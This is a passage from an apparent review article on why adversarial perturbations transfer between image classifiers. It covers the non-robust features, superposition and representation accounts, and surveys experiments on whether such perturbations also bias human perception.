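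| Classifier | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic (also uses products of pixel pairs) | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A pattern that came only from the data partly fooled all four classifiers. It fooled the convolutional network least, so class averages explain at most part of the transfer between convolutional networks, which most transfer research uses.

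The same researchers built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier on ordinary 3s and 7s, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two pixels identified the digit perfectly, but a linear classifier cannot compute products, so it continued to use the strokes. Small perturbations still fooled each classifier, but those that fooled one did not fool the other.

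Two classifiers can both be accurate and easily fooled on the same task without sharing a weakness. Transfer depends on whether they learned to use the same cues.

### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks share cues, many of which are real patterns in the data that people don't notice. A classifier is trained only to be accurate, so it will use any pattern that predicts the label. Its training doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

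They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if this is still true after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

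E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test, even with γ set to 0. For example, suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5 for each of two features. If an attacker can lower the first average by at most 0.1, it stays at 0.4 or above, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower the second average by 0.8, it falls to −0.3, and that feature now indicates the wrong class on average.

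If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a pattern will affect every network that relies on it.

### The relabelling experiment

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels look wrong to people. The procedure was:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images.
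2. Take each training image and choose a target class for it.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

A picture of a dog might now look the same but carry the label "cat". A person who learned the classes from this collection would learn nothing useful about cats. The perturbations were small. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, the L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 levels per color value if spread evenly.

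The researchers chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the object's visible shape is almost no help in predicting the label. With fixed targets, all images of a class get the same wrong label, so shapes are misleading. If all dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns from shapes will misclassify ordinary dogs as cats.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
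|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so even the network trained with fixed targets learned a lot about the real classes. Only the perturbations connected its training images to those classes.

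The experiment also supports the link to transfer. The researchers made a relabelled set with a ResNet-50 and trained five network designs on it. The designs that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by perturbations from the ResNet-50 when trained normally. The theory predicts this pattern, but five designs is a small sample, and the designs differ in other ways too.

### Does the new network really learn non-robust features?

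Perturbations aimed at "cat" might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible cat features. With random targets, nothing else in the image predicts the label, so a network could learn from even weak traces. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that at least 23.5 percentage points of a network's 88% accuracy could come from these robust features.

Leakage is a poorer explanation for the results with fixed targets, because any faint trace of a cat has to compete with a clearly visible dog. Ilyas and colleagues say that in this version their networks learned the invisible association better than the visible one, but this depends on the set-up. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8 levels. The new network gave the correct class for 23.7% of ordinary images and the label paired with their shape in training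 for 40.4%. With a large L2 budget, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The network learned something real from the perturbations in both cases, but under the L∞ budget it learned more from shapes.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment published alongside Goh's and Nakkiran's, attributes the result to distillation, in which one network learns by copying another's answers. The labels in the relabelled set are the first network's answers, so the new network might reconstruct the first network's behaviour from them. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be recovering the first one's weights. If it is instead learning the features the first network used, the result agrees with their theory.

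There is also a problem with the definition of non-robust features, which Nakkiran argues is empty because every data set has features that meet it. If a robust feature is combined with a response to some pattern that never occurs in real images, the combined feature is exactly as useful on real images as the original, but an attacker can reverse it by inserting the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal definition allows such combinations, but point out that a network could not learn the real classes from them. On this view, the case for non-robust features rests more on the relabelling experiment than on the definition.

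### Perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran also showed that an attacker can find perturbations with no useful features in them. He trained a ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) to attack, and ten more as helpers. He then searched for perturbations that reduce

L(attacked network, target class) + average over the ten helpers of L(helper, correct class)

where L is the loss, which is low when a network is confident of the class named. The result is an image that the attacked network assigns to the target class while the helpers still classify it correctly. He tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet18 that had played no part in the search.

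| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Gets the target class from a new network | Accuracy after the relabelling experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ budget | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard, L2 budget | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

One researcher made perturbations that worked almost perfectly on the attacked network and hardly at all on a new one. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the real classes. Its accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% were below the 10% expected from guessing because it learned the misleading shapes instead.

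A network has some weaknesses that it shares with other networks and some that it doesn't. Nakkiran calls the unshared ones "bugs", and shows how they can arise with a simple task, telling all-black images from all-white ones when the pixels are slightly noisy and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a good classifier could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass through the training data. Once it had trained long enough to fit nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. Nothing fragile in the data predicts the class here, so the weakness seems to come from memorising the wrong labels.

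Nakkiran meant this as a criticism, but his main result strengthens the features account of transfer. The perturbations from which a new network learned nothing were the same ones that failed to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations exploit useful features, and that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the trend they had found between learning and transfer. Nakkiran's result also counts against the distillation objection, because his relabelled images matched the attacked network's predictions as well as the standard ones did.

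### Do the features help networks trained in other ways?

All of these networks learned by supervised training, in which every image comes with a label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks trained without labels. They used three other methods:

- Contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered copies of the same image alike.
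- Masked image modelling, which hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion, which trains a network to remove noise.

They made one set of images containing mainly the features that a standard supervised network uses, and another containing mainly those that a robust one uses. They trained networks on each set with all four methods, then put a simple linear classifier on top to see how much each network had learned about the classes. To get a score, they divided the accuracy with these images by the accuracy with ordinary images, and they reported the lowest score among the four methods.

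On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. With supervised training alone, the two kinds had seemed almost equally useful, scoring 0.854 and 0.823 in the earlier experiments.

Transfer followed the same pattern. With perturbations limited to 4 levels, they transferred easily between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method rather than "real" features.

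That conclusion depends on their definition of "real", which requires a feature to help under every method they tried. A pattern can predict the class well without being much use for filling in a hidden patch. The results show only that networks don't pick up every predictive pattern in their data, and that the training method affects which ones they pick up. Mamede and colleagues similarly found that perturbations were much more likely to transfer between deepfake detectors that shared the same pretraining. The successful attacks on commercial vision-language models are not clear counterexamples, since those models' image encoders may have been trained in much the same way as the open ones.

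Li and colleagues also tested whether robust features are enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had found that a network trained normally on images containing only robust features resisted attack fairly well. Li and colleagues used a stronger attack and found that little of this resistance remained. Patterns in the data are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability.

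### Same function, different insides

Networks can give the same answers while representing images quite differently internally. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) use this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. They distinguish attacks that change the input, such as the pixels, from attacks that directly change a network's internal representation.

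Their proof is short. Let a network turn an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), its representation, and compute its score as a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Now build a second network by transforming the representation with an invertible matrix Q, such as a rotation, and adjusting the weights to compensate:

φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x)  and  w′ = Qᵀw

If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the second network's score is

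f′(x + δ) = (Qᵀw) · Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ) = f(x + δ)

Q and its inverse cancel out, so the perturbation has exactly the same effect on both networks. Suppose the attacker instead adds a perturbation d to the representation. The first network's score changes by w · d, but the second network's changes by

(Qᵀw) · d = w · Qd

The two changes are equal only if Q leaves the effect of d unchanged. For example, let w = (1, 0) and d = (1, 0), so the first network's score rises by 1. If Q is a rotation by 90 degrees, Qd is (0, 1), and the second network's score does not change.

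Two networks' representations are very unlikely to line up by chance when they have many dimensions. If the representations differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, the share of a perturbation's effect that transfers averages 0 and has a typical size of √(2/(πH)). For the last layer of a ResNet18, which has 512 dimensions, the typical size is about 3.5%, and the effect goes in the wrong direction half the time.

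Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random initialization. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make networks assign them all to another chosen class. They attacked one, three, five or seven networks at a time, perturbing either the pixels or one of several internal layers. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the attacked networks but rarely on the others. Those applied to the first layer transferred occasionally, and the researchers suggest this is because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there. Allowing larger perturbations or attacking more networks did not make the internal perturbations transfer.

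They found broadly the same split in language models, although internal perturbations did transfer between models whose representations were closely aligned.

The proof clarifies that the attacks on commercial models described earlier count as input attacks, because they change pixels, even though they aim to change how an encoder represents a picture. It also explains why transfer doesn't require two networks to have matching internal layers.

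However, the proof assumes most of what needs explaining about transfer between real networks, because it starts with two networks that give identical answers to every possible image, including perturbed ones. Real networks mostly agree on ordinary photographs, but nothing guarantees that they agree on perturbed ones. For example, two networks with the same design and training data gave different answers on nearly every image with Nakkiran's perturbations. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

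### Interference between features

A network may need to represent more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call the resulting overlap between features superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested that superposition could make networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. In small artificial networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. The paper was cautious about how much superposition explains in practice, but noted that it might also account for transfer.

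To see how overlap causes trouble, picture each feature as an arrow in the space of a layer's activations. With as many dimensions as features, all the arrows can be at right angles, and the network can read each feature without disturbance from the others. With fewer dimensions, some arrows must overlap. When the network reads feature j, it then gets

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

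where aᵢ is how active feature i is, and vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between the two arrows. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can change many features slightly, each in whichever direction helps. If 50 features overlap with j by 0.1, and the attacker shifts each of them by 0.1 in the right direction, the reading of j changes by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. No single feature has moved by more than 0.1.

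Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in a made-up task where they could compute everything exactly. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network has to squeeze the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. To push an answer from class j to class k, the best perturbation changes each piece of evidence in proportion to

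vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ)

where vᵢ is the arrow for the class that the evidence belongs to. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found were very close to this prediction, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at all. Any change big enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

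The formula depends only on the angles between arrows, so rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the best perturbation. Two networks should therefore share perturbations if their arrows form the same pattern, even if one pattern is rotated relative to the other. This fits the proof by Gupta and colleagues.

The training data leads two networks to arrange their features in the same pattern. A network does better if features that often occur together don't interfere much with each other, and this restricts how it can arrange them. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three versions of the task and tested transfer between 45 pairs of networks for each version.

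| Correlations in the training data | Effect on the arrangement of features | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Global: the classes form a ring, and neighbours are often active together | Almost the same in every network | 98% |
| Paired: each class tends to be active with one partner | Partly fixed | 33% |
| None: all inputs vary independently | Different in every network | 5% |

Both networks in each pair learned from the same kind of data. Transfer fell because weaker correlations constrained each network less, so the two could more easily learn different arrangements.

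These rates come from the artificial task. To look for the same mechanism in image classifiers, the researchers trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They used the arrows to predict how a perturbation from one class to another would change the scores of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Networks trained from different random starts also had similar patterns of overlap, with related classes such as cats and dogs closer together.

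The effect is clearest in networks too inaccurate for practical use. With two dimensions for ten classes, accuracy on ordinary images was 58.7%, compared with 89.3% with ten dimensions. But the researchers also found the same pattern without a narrow layer when they strengthened weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small. As the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

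Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. Adversarial training also affected superposition in a ResNet18.

Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that interference is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary, and their results support this. Attacks still succeeded on the image classifiers with ten dimensions for ten classes, where interference predicted little of what the perturbations did. Nakkiran's black and white images are also hard to explain by interference, since a network needs only one feature to tell them apart.

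### Which accounts conflict, and what do they predict about people?

Gradient alignment is compatible with all the other accounts, because perturbations transfer only if whatever two networks share makes them respond similarly to the same small changes. The proof about internal representations also leaves the cause open. Several causes may well operate together. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks of the same design may have similar sensitivities close to a given image, while networks with the same training data may learn overlapping features even if their designs differ.

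The features and interference accounts partly conflict. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a pattern is fragile because of the data, so any network that uses it becomes vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. But both groups trace transfer to the training data, and a network could rely on faint patterns and also store them in overlapping directions. Li and colleagues doubt that the patterns are useful outside one method of training, so they disagree with Ilyas and colleagues more sharply than Stevinson and colleagues do.

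The accounts differ most in what they imply about how perturbations affect people. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "incomprehensible to humans". If perturbations consist only of such features, they should not make people any more likely to choose the target class. The view that perturbations exploit shortcuts learned in supervised training also suggests this, since people don't learn to see from a million labelled photographs.

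Other versions of the features account do allow for an effect on people. If robust features leak into perturbations, as Goh found, people might respond weakly to those perturbations. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features are entangled with robust, meaningful ones, so a perturbation can look like noise and still be related to something people recognise. In an extreme case, Tramèr and colleagues shifted digits towards another class, and the other digit is faintly visible in some of them.

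Gradient alignment can't predict whether perturbations will affect people until someone measures how people respond. But if human judgement is even slightly aligned with a network's gradient, people should lean slightly towards the target, and more so as the perturbation budget grows. The proof by Gupta and colleagues removes one reason to rule this out, because it implies that a brain and a network can respond alike to the same pixels even if they have nothing in common internally. Interference could also affect people if brains, like networks, pack features into overlapping patterns shaped by the correlations in natural images, but none of the experiments on interference tested this.

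Awad and colleagues think that robust networks produce transferable perturbations because these networks rely on general, visually meaningful features. If they are right, perturbations from robust networks should influence people more than perturbations of the same size from standard networks.

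## Do perturbations made for networks also sway people?

Perturbations made for networks do sway people, but only slightly. In the best-controlled experiments so far, people chose a perturbation's target class about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Detecting an effect this small takes a special kind of task, because an ordinary naming test would give much the same result whether people are slightly sensitive to perturbations or completely insensitive. Someone shown a perturbed photograph of a dog will call it a dog, even if the perturbation adds a little evidence for "cat", because that evidence is far too weak to change the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues call the visible object the "predominant signal" and the perturbation the "subordinate signal". The subordinate signal usually decides a network's answer, while the predominant signal nearly always decides a person's.

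Experimenters have got round this either by showing the picture so briefly that people are often unsure what it was, or by asking a question that people can't answer from the visible object alone.

Less direct evidence leaves the question open. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy or naturally varying images must also have adversarial examples. People make such mistakes, so the argument would apply to them, but the perturbations that fool them needn't be the ones that fool networks. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study in which early visual areas represented adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. Perturbations could hardly affect people's choices without such a difference, but the brain may still ignore it when identifying an object.

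### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

In their 2018 experiment, Elsayed and colleagues showed people images only briefly. They attacked ten networks together, after giving each one an extra first layer that imitates the eye. Human vision gets coarser away from the centre of gaze, so this layer blurred each image more towards its edges. They calculated the amount of blur from measurements of macaque vision and from the size and distance of the screen. The blur kept the attack from relying on fine detail near the edges that a person could not have seen.

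The attack averaged the ten networks' scores and changed pixel values by up to 32 levels. For their main test, the researchers kept only images that all ten networks assigned to the target class. Two networks that were not used to make the attack also chose the target class 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the network and the kind of picture.

The 38 participants worked at the researchers' institute but not on the team's projects. In each session, participants chose between one pair of answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The researchers had removed pictures whose colours revealed the answer, such as those with large green lawns, which almost always showed dogs.

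On each trial, a participant sat 61 cm from the screen and looked at a cross for half a second to a second. A picture about 15 cm wide then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, followed for 20 milliseconds each. Masks limit how long the brain can keep processing the picture. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

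The pictures were of four kinds:

- Clean photographs of one of the two classes.
- The same photographs, perturbed towards the other class in the pair.
- The same photographs, with each perturbation flipped upside down before the researchers added it.
- Photographs of something else entirely, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two answers. Here the researchers raised the perturbation budget to 40 levels.

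The flipped perturbations changed the unseen networks' answers on at most 1.5% of images, so they were a suitable control for general damage to the picture.

People made more mistakes on the perturbed photographs than on either the clean or the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report this comparison again as their Experiment 1, put the rise in the error rate over the flipped versions at 4 to 9 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval). The effect was not universal, as the number of people who did worse on the perturbed photographs shows:

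| Answers offered | People tested | Less accurate than on clean photographs | Less accurate than on flipped versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If flipping the pattern made no difference, about half of each group would do worse on the perturbed photographs than on those with the flipped pattern. Across the three groups, 61 out of 91 did worse, but many people were counted more than once because the groups overlap.

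Neither answer is correct for the aeroplane pictures, so the perturbation can only affect which wrong answer people choose. People chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of answers, most often for spiders and snakes and least often for the vegetables. General damage to the picture can't explain this, because a blotchy aeroplane should look no more like a dog than like a cat.

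The bias was clear when people answered quickly but not statistically significant when they answered slowly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered faster when the perturbation had made them more confident. They also report a perfect inverse correlation between bias and response time across the three pairs of answers, but three points are weak evidence.

When the researchers looked through the images, they noticed that the perturbations often disrupted or strengthened object edges, changed textures, and altered dark areas, where small changes are easier to see. They did not test which of these changes affected people.

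### What the flipped control leaves open

All seven people who wrote the 2018 study also worked on the 2023 one, which acknowledges weaknesses in the earlier experiment. Participants had only two answers to choose from, so they couldn't report that a picture looked like something else. They may have made more mistakes on perturbed dogs because the dogs looked less like dogs, rather than more like cats. The perturbation budget of 32 levels was also larger than attacks on networks normally use. Finally, a perturbation may cover the parts of the picture that distinguish a dog from a cat, while the flipped version covers other parts.

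To test this last possibility, Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% on the perturbed photographs and 8.9% on the flipped ones. A hidden feature stays hidden however long someone looks, so they accept that hidden features may account for some of the original effect.

The result also weakens the 2018 conclusion by Elsayed and colleagues that their images fool people only when viewing time is short. They suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which have less time to act in a brief glimpse, might protect people who can look for longer. But with unlimited time, the perturbed images still caused somewhat more mistakes than the flipped ones.

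The aeroplane pictures avoid most of these problems, because covering part of an aeroplane doesn't favour either wrong answer. But they had the largest perturbations in the experiment, and people saw them as briefly as the others.

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), Wichmann and Geirhos argue that many readers have read too much into the 2018 study. They point out that people got only about 75% of the answers right even without perturbations, that the pictures were large enough to extend into peripheral vision, and that the two answer choices were always related classes. They consider this design sensible for studying a small effect, but they don't think it tests normal object recognition. Their point about related classes applies less to the aeroplane pictures, where the object was unrelated to both answer choices.

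### Two versions of one picture

For their next three experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. They used a paired choice, in which a person sees two versions of the same photograph side by side and picks the one that looks more like a named class. Both versions show the same object, so the person can't choose based on the object alone. They also dropped the time limit and left the pictures on the screen until the person chose.

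The researchers computed the perturbations from six networks. At each step of the attack, random transformations rotated the image by up to 30 degrees, shrank it to as little as half its width and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width. The researchers kept the retina-like blur from 2018, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important, but did not detect a reliable increase in the effect on people from using it.

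About 390 people took part in each experiment online, roughly 100 for each target class or pair of classes. The researchers asked them to use their own perceptual judgement and told them their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task. The task had 104 trials, including eight with an obvious answer, such as which of two unperturbed images, a dog and a cat, looked more like a cat. The researchers ended the task early for anyone who got one of these wrong (or two, in Experiment 4) and discarded their data.

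Experiment 2 used photographs of the named class. A cat picture, for example, appeared in two versions, one perturbed to make networks more confident it was a cat and the other to make them less confident. "Which image looks more cat-like?" is a natural question to ask about such a pair, but a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, or less cat-like by blurring it. A person who preferred the sharper picture would then agree with the networks without being sensitive to anything specific to cats.

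**Experiment 3** used photographs of other things. One version of each photograph had a perturbation towards cat, for example, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The two patterns are mirror images, so neither is sharper, stronger or more colourful. This is a stricter control than the upside-down flip of 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. However, once added to a photograph, a pattern may still stand out more in its original position than in its mirrored one, and people could then simply choose the version that looks more distorted.

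Experiment 4 deals with this by comparing two versions of an image that both have real targeted perturbations, but towards different classes, such as a vase perturbed towards cat and the same vase perturbed towards truck. In some blocks of trials people had to pick the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one.

To see why this helps, let p be how often people pick the cat version when asked about cats, and q how often they pick that same version when asked about trucks. Their choices match the perturbations when they pick the cat version for cats and the other version for trucks, so

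share of matching choices = ( p + (1 − q) ) / 2

Suppose the cat version is uglier and people pick it 70% of the time, whatever the question. Their choices then match the question 70% of the time when it is about cats and 30% of the time when it is about the other class, which averages to 50%. A general preference for one picture therefore cancels out, and the share of matching choices can exceed 50% only if people pick the cat version more often when the question is about cats.

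The four pairs of targets were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. ImageNet has 120 classes of dog but only 7 of bottle, which might have given the attack more ways to suggest a dog, so the researchers used only 7 dog classes, picked at random for each picture.

The weakness of Experiment 4 is that its question makes little sense. People asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may interpret the task in different ways, but that would probably add noise to their answers rather than create agreement with the networks.

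### How far people lean

In all three experiments, people chose the predicted version more than half the time. A bias of 5 points here means choosing it 55% of the time.

| Experiment | The two versions | People | Mean bias over all budgets (95% interval) | Cohen's d at 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Towards and away from the picture's own class | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.18 |
| 3 | Towards another class, and the same pattern mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.20 |
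| 4 | Towards two different classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

The bias grew with the perturbation budget. Its size also depended on the target, and in Experiments 3 and 4 it grew faster for some targets than for others. But it was above chance for each of the four targets or target pairs in every experiment, so no single class accounts for the result.

The most surprising finding is that even perturbations of 2 levels had an effect. In Experiment 4, people chose the predicted version on 52% of trials at this budget. The number of trials makes it unlikely that this difference from 50% was due to chance. In n choices between two equal options, chance typically moves the share by about 0.5/√n, so an effect of 2 percentage points is twice the typical chance error at 2,500 choices. If the 96 ordinary trials were evenly divided among the four budgets, the 389 people made about 9,300 choices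 at 2 levels. After correcting for testing several budgets, the researchers calculated a 0.002 probability of a result at least this far from 50% if there were no real effect.

Cohen's d is the average bias divided by the standard deviation between people. An average of 2 points with a d of 0.18 implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. If everyone had chosen at random on their 24 trials, it would have been about 10. Nearly all the variation between people at this budget could therefore be chance, and these data provide little evidence that a few people were highly sensitive while the rest were unaffected.

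Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, even though the perturbations influenced their choices. They note that psychologists have often found that people use perceptual signals too weak to be aware of.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, tried the task on an audience in a talk called *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He showed one pair of images with a budget of 2 levels and asked for a show of hands on which looked more like a cat. By his estimate, the image with the cat perturbation got about 50% more votes than the other, or roughly 60% of the total. That is a much larger effect than the 2 or 3 points he gives for the experiments at this budget. The demonstration illustrates the effect well but doesn't measure it, because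 he used only one pair of images and people could see each other's hands.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Veerabadran and colleagues tested several other ways in which their results could have come about.

In a separate experiment, people found the perturbed images from Experiment 3 more distorted than the mirrored versions, so distortion could have explained the choices in Experiment 3. Further analysis indicated that people had not based their choices on distortion. Experiment 4 independently supports this, because choosing the more distorted picture there would give a result of 50%.

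**Salience.** Some perturbations are easy to see, such as a texture in an otherwise plain sky. The researchers measured visibility with a standard formula for how much an image's structure has changed, and found no credible evidence that more visible perturbations had a larger effect. They should have had a larger effect if people noticed them and worked out what they were meant to suggest.

A small average effect can come from a few images with very large effects. In Experiment 4, the researchers calculated the bias for each image and tested whether the values followed a normal, bell-shaped distribution. In almost all conditions, they found no credible evidence of a departure from normality. Such a test can miss a small departure, but it would probably have detected a result that depended on a handful of extreme images.

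People would naturally notice a perturbation that really turned an omelette into a cat. To check for this, the researchers showed people single perturbed images and asked them to classify the object. People made relatively few mistakes, even at 16 levels.

When the researchers shuffled the data and reran the analysis, all the effects disappeared, as they should if they depend on which perturbation each person saw.

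The perturbations may still have been visible. Zhao and colleagues asked people to pick out the perturbed images from a mixture of clean images and images from their attack on vision-language models. People spotted 42% of the perturbed images when the budget was 16 levels and 27.4% when it was 8. Visibility also depends heavily on the attack, so the budget alone is a poor guide to it. When people had to pick the 20 most perturbed images out of 40, all with a budget of 16 levels, they picked 84% of those from one older attack but only about 30% of those from Zhao and colleagues' method. We can't infer from these figures how visible the perturbations in the paired-choice experiments were, because those came from yet another method.

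### Why people lean so much less than networks

Veerabadran and colleagues also gave an unseen network the paired choice from Experiment 4. At 2 levels, the network chose the predicted version on 85.3% of trials, compared with 52% for people. Guessing would give 50%, so the network's margin above chance was almost 18 times as large as people's.

Some of the difference comes from inattention. A person who isn't looking properly guesses, which pulls the average towards 50%. If people pay attention on a share a of trials and then choose correctly with probability c, the overall share is

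0.5 + a · (c − 0.5)

If people were as sensitive as the network but inattention hid it, c would be 0.853. An overall share of 52% would then require a to be about 0.06, meaning that people ignored the pictures on 94% of trials. People that inattentive would not have passed the trials with obvious answers. Veerabadran and colleagues also consider inattention a minor factor.

The comparison may still exaggerate the difference in sensitivity, because the two percentages measure how often people and the network choose the predicted version, which only partly reflects how strongly each responds to the perturbation. A network normally gives the same scores every time it receives the same image, so even a tiny difference in score determines its choice. Human judgements vary from one look to the next, and this variation can hide a small effect.

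For the rest of the gap, the researchers suggest four differences between people and the networks that produced the perturbations:

- People learn from a much richer environment than a collection of photographs. Networks trained on more images tend to be harder to fool.
- People use vision for many purposes, while these networks learned only to classify. Training a network on several tasks at once can make it more robust on each.
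- People perceive a scene as separate objects in three dimensions. Networks that explicitly separate objects from their background, or represent depth, have shown some gains in robustness.
- The brain is full of feedback connections, while information in these networks flows in one direction. Some networks with feedback are more robust.

Each suggestion rests on experiments with networks, and the 2023 study tested none of them on people. All four differences could contribute. The suggestions concern only the size of the effect. They don't explain why people lean in the same direction as networks, or why the human bias on individual images is weakly correlated with an unseen network's.

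### When people simply name the picture

No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of the paired-choice experiments. The team has made the participants' responses public, so others can at least check the analysis. A correction to the paper (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024, *Author Correction*) fixes picture credits and missing references and does not change the results.

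The closest independent test, by Gaziv and colleagues, at first seems to contradict the earlier findings. They showed people perturbed photographs for 200 milliseconds without a visual mask and asked them to choose among nine classes, such as dog, bird and crab. Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 did not make people choose the target class more often, but those from robust networks did. The standard network's perturbations had a very weak effect when the aim was only to cause any wrong answer.

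This is not a failed replication, because the task was different. Most importantly, the correct class was among the nine answers, so people could choose based on the visible object. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that people could still name the object in a perturbed picture. People could easily favor one of two nearly identical pictures by a few points without changing what they call either one. Gaziv and colleagues also attacked a single network instead of several together, which usually makes perturbations transfer less well even between networks.

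Wichmann and Geirhos argue that, under the definition researchers apply to networks, a picture is an adversarial example for people only if a tiny change to an ordinary picture makes them assign it to an arbitrary wrong class. They believe this is impossible, and call their claim the "crocodile conjecture". A ResNet-50 labels a photograph of bananas as a crocodile after a change of at most 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels. They predict that no change of that size will make a person see a crocodile.

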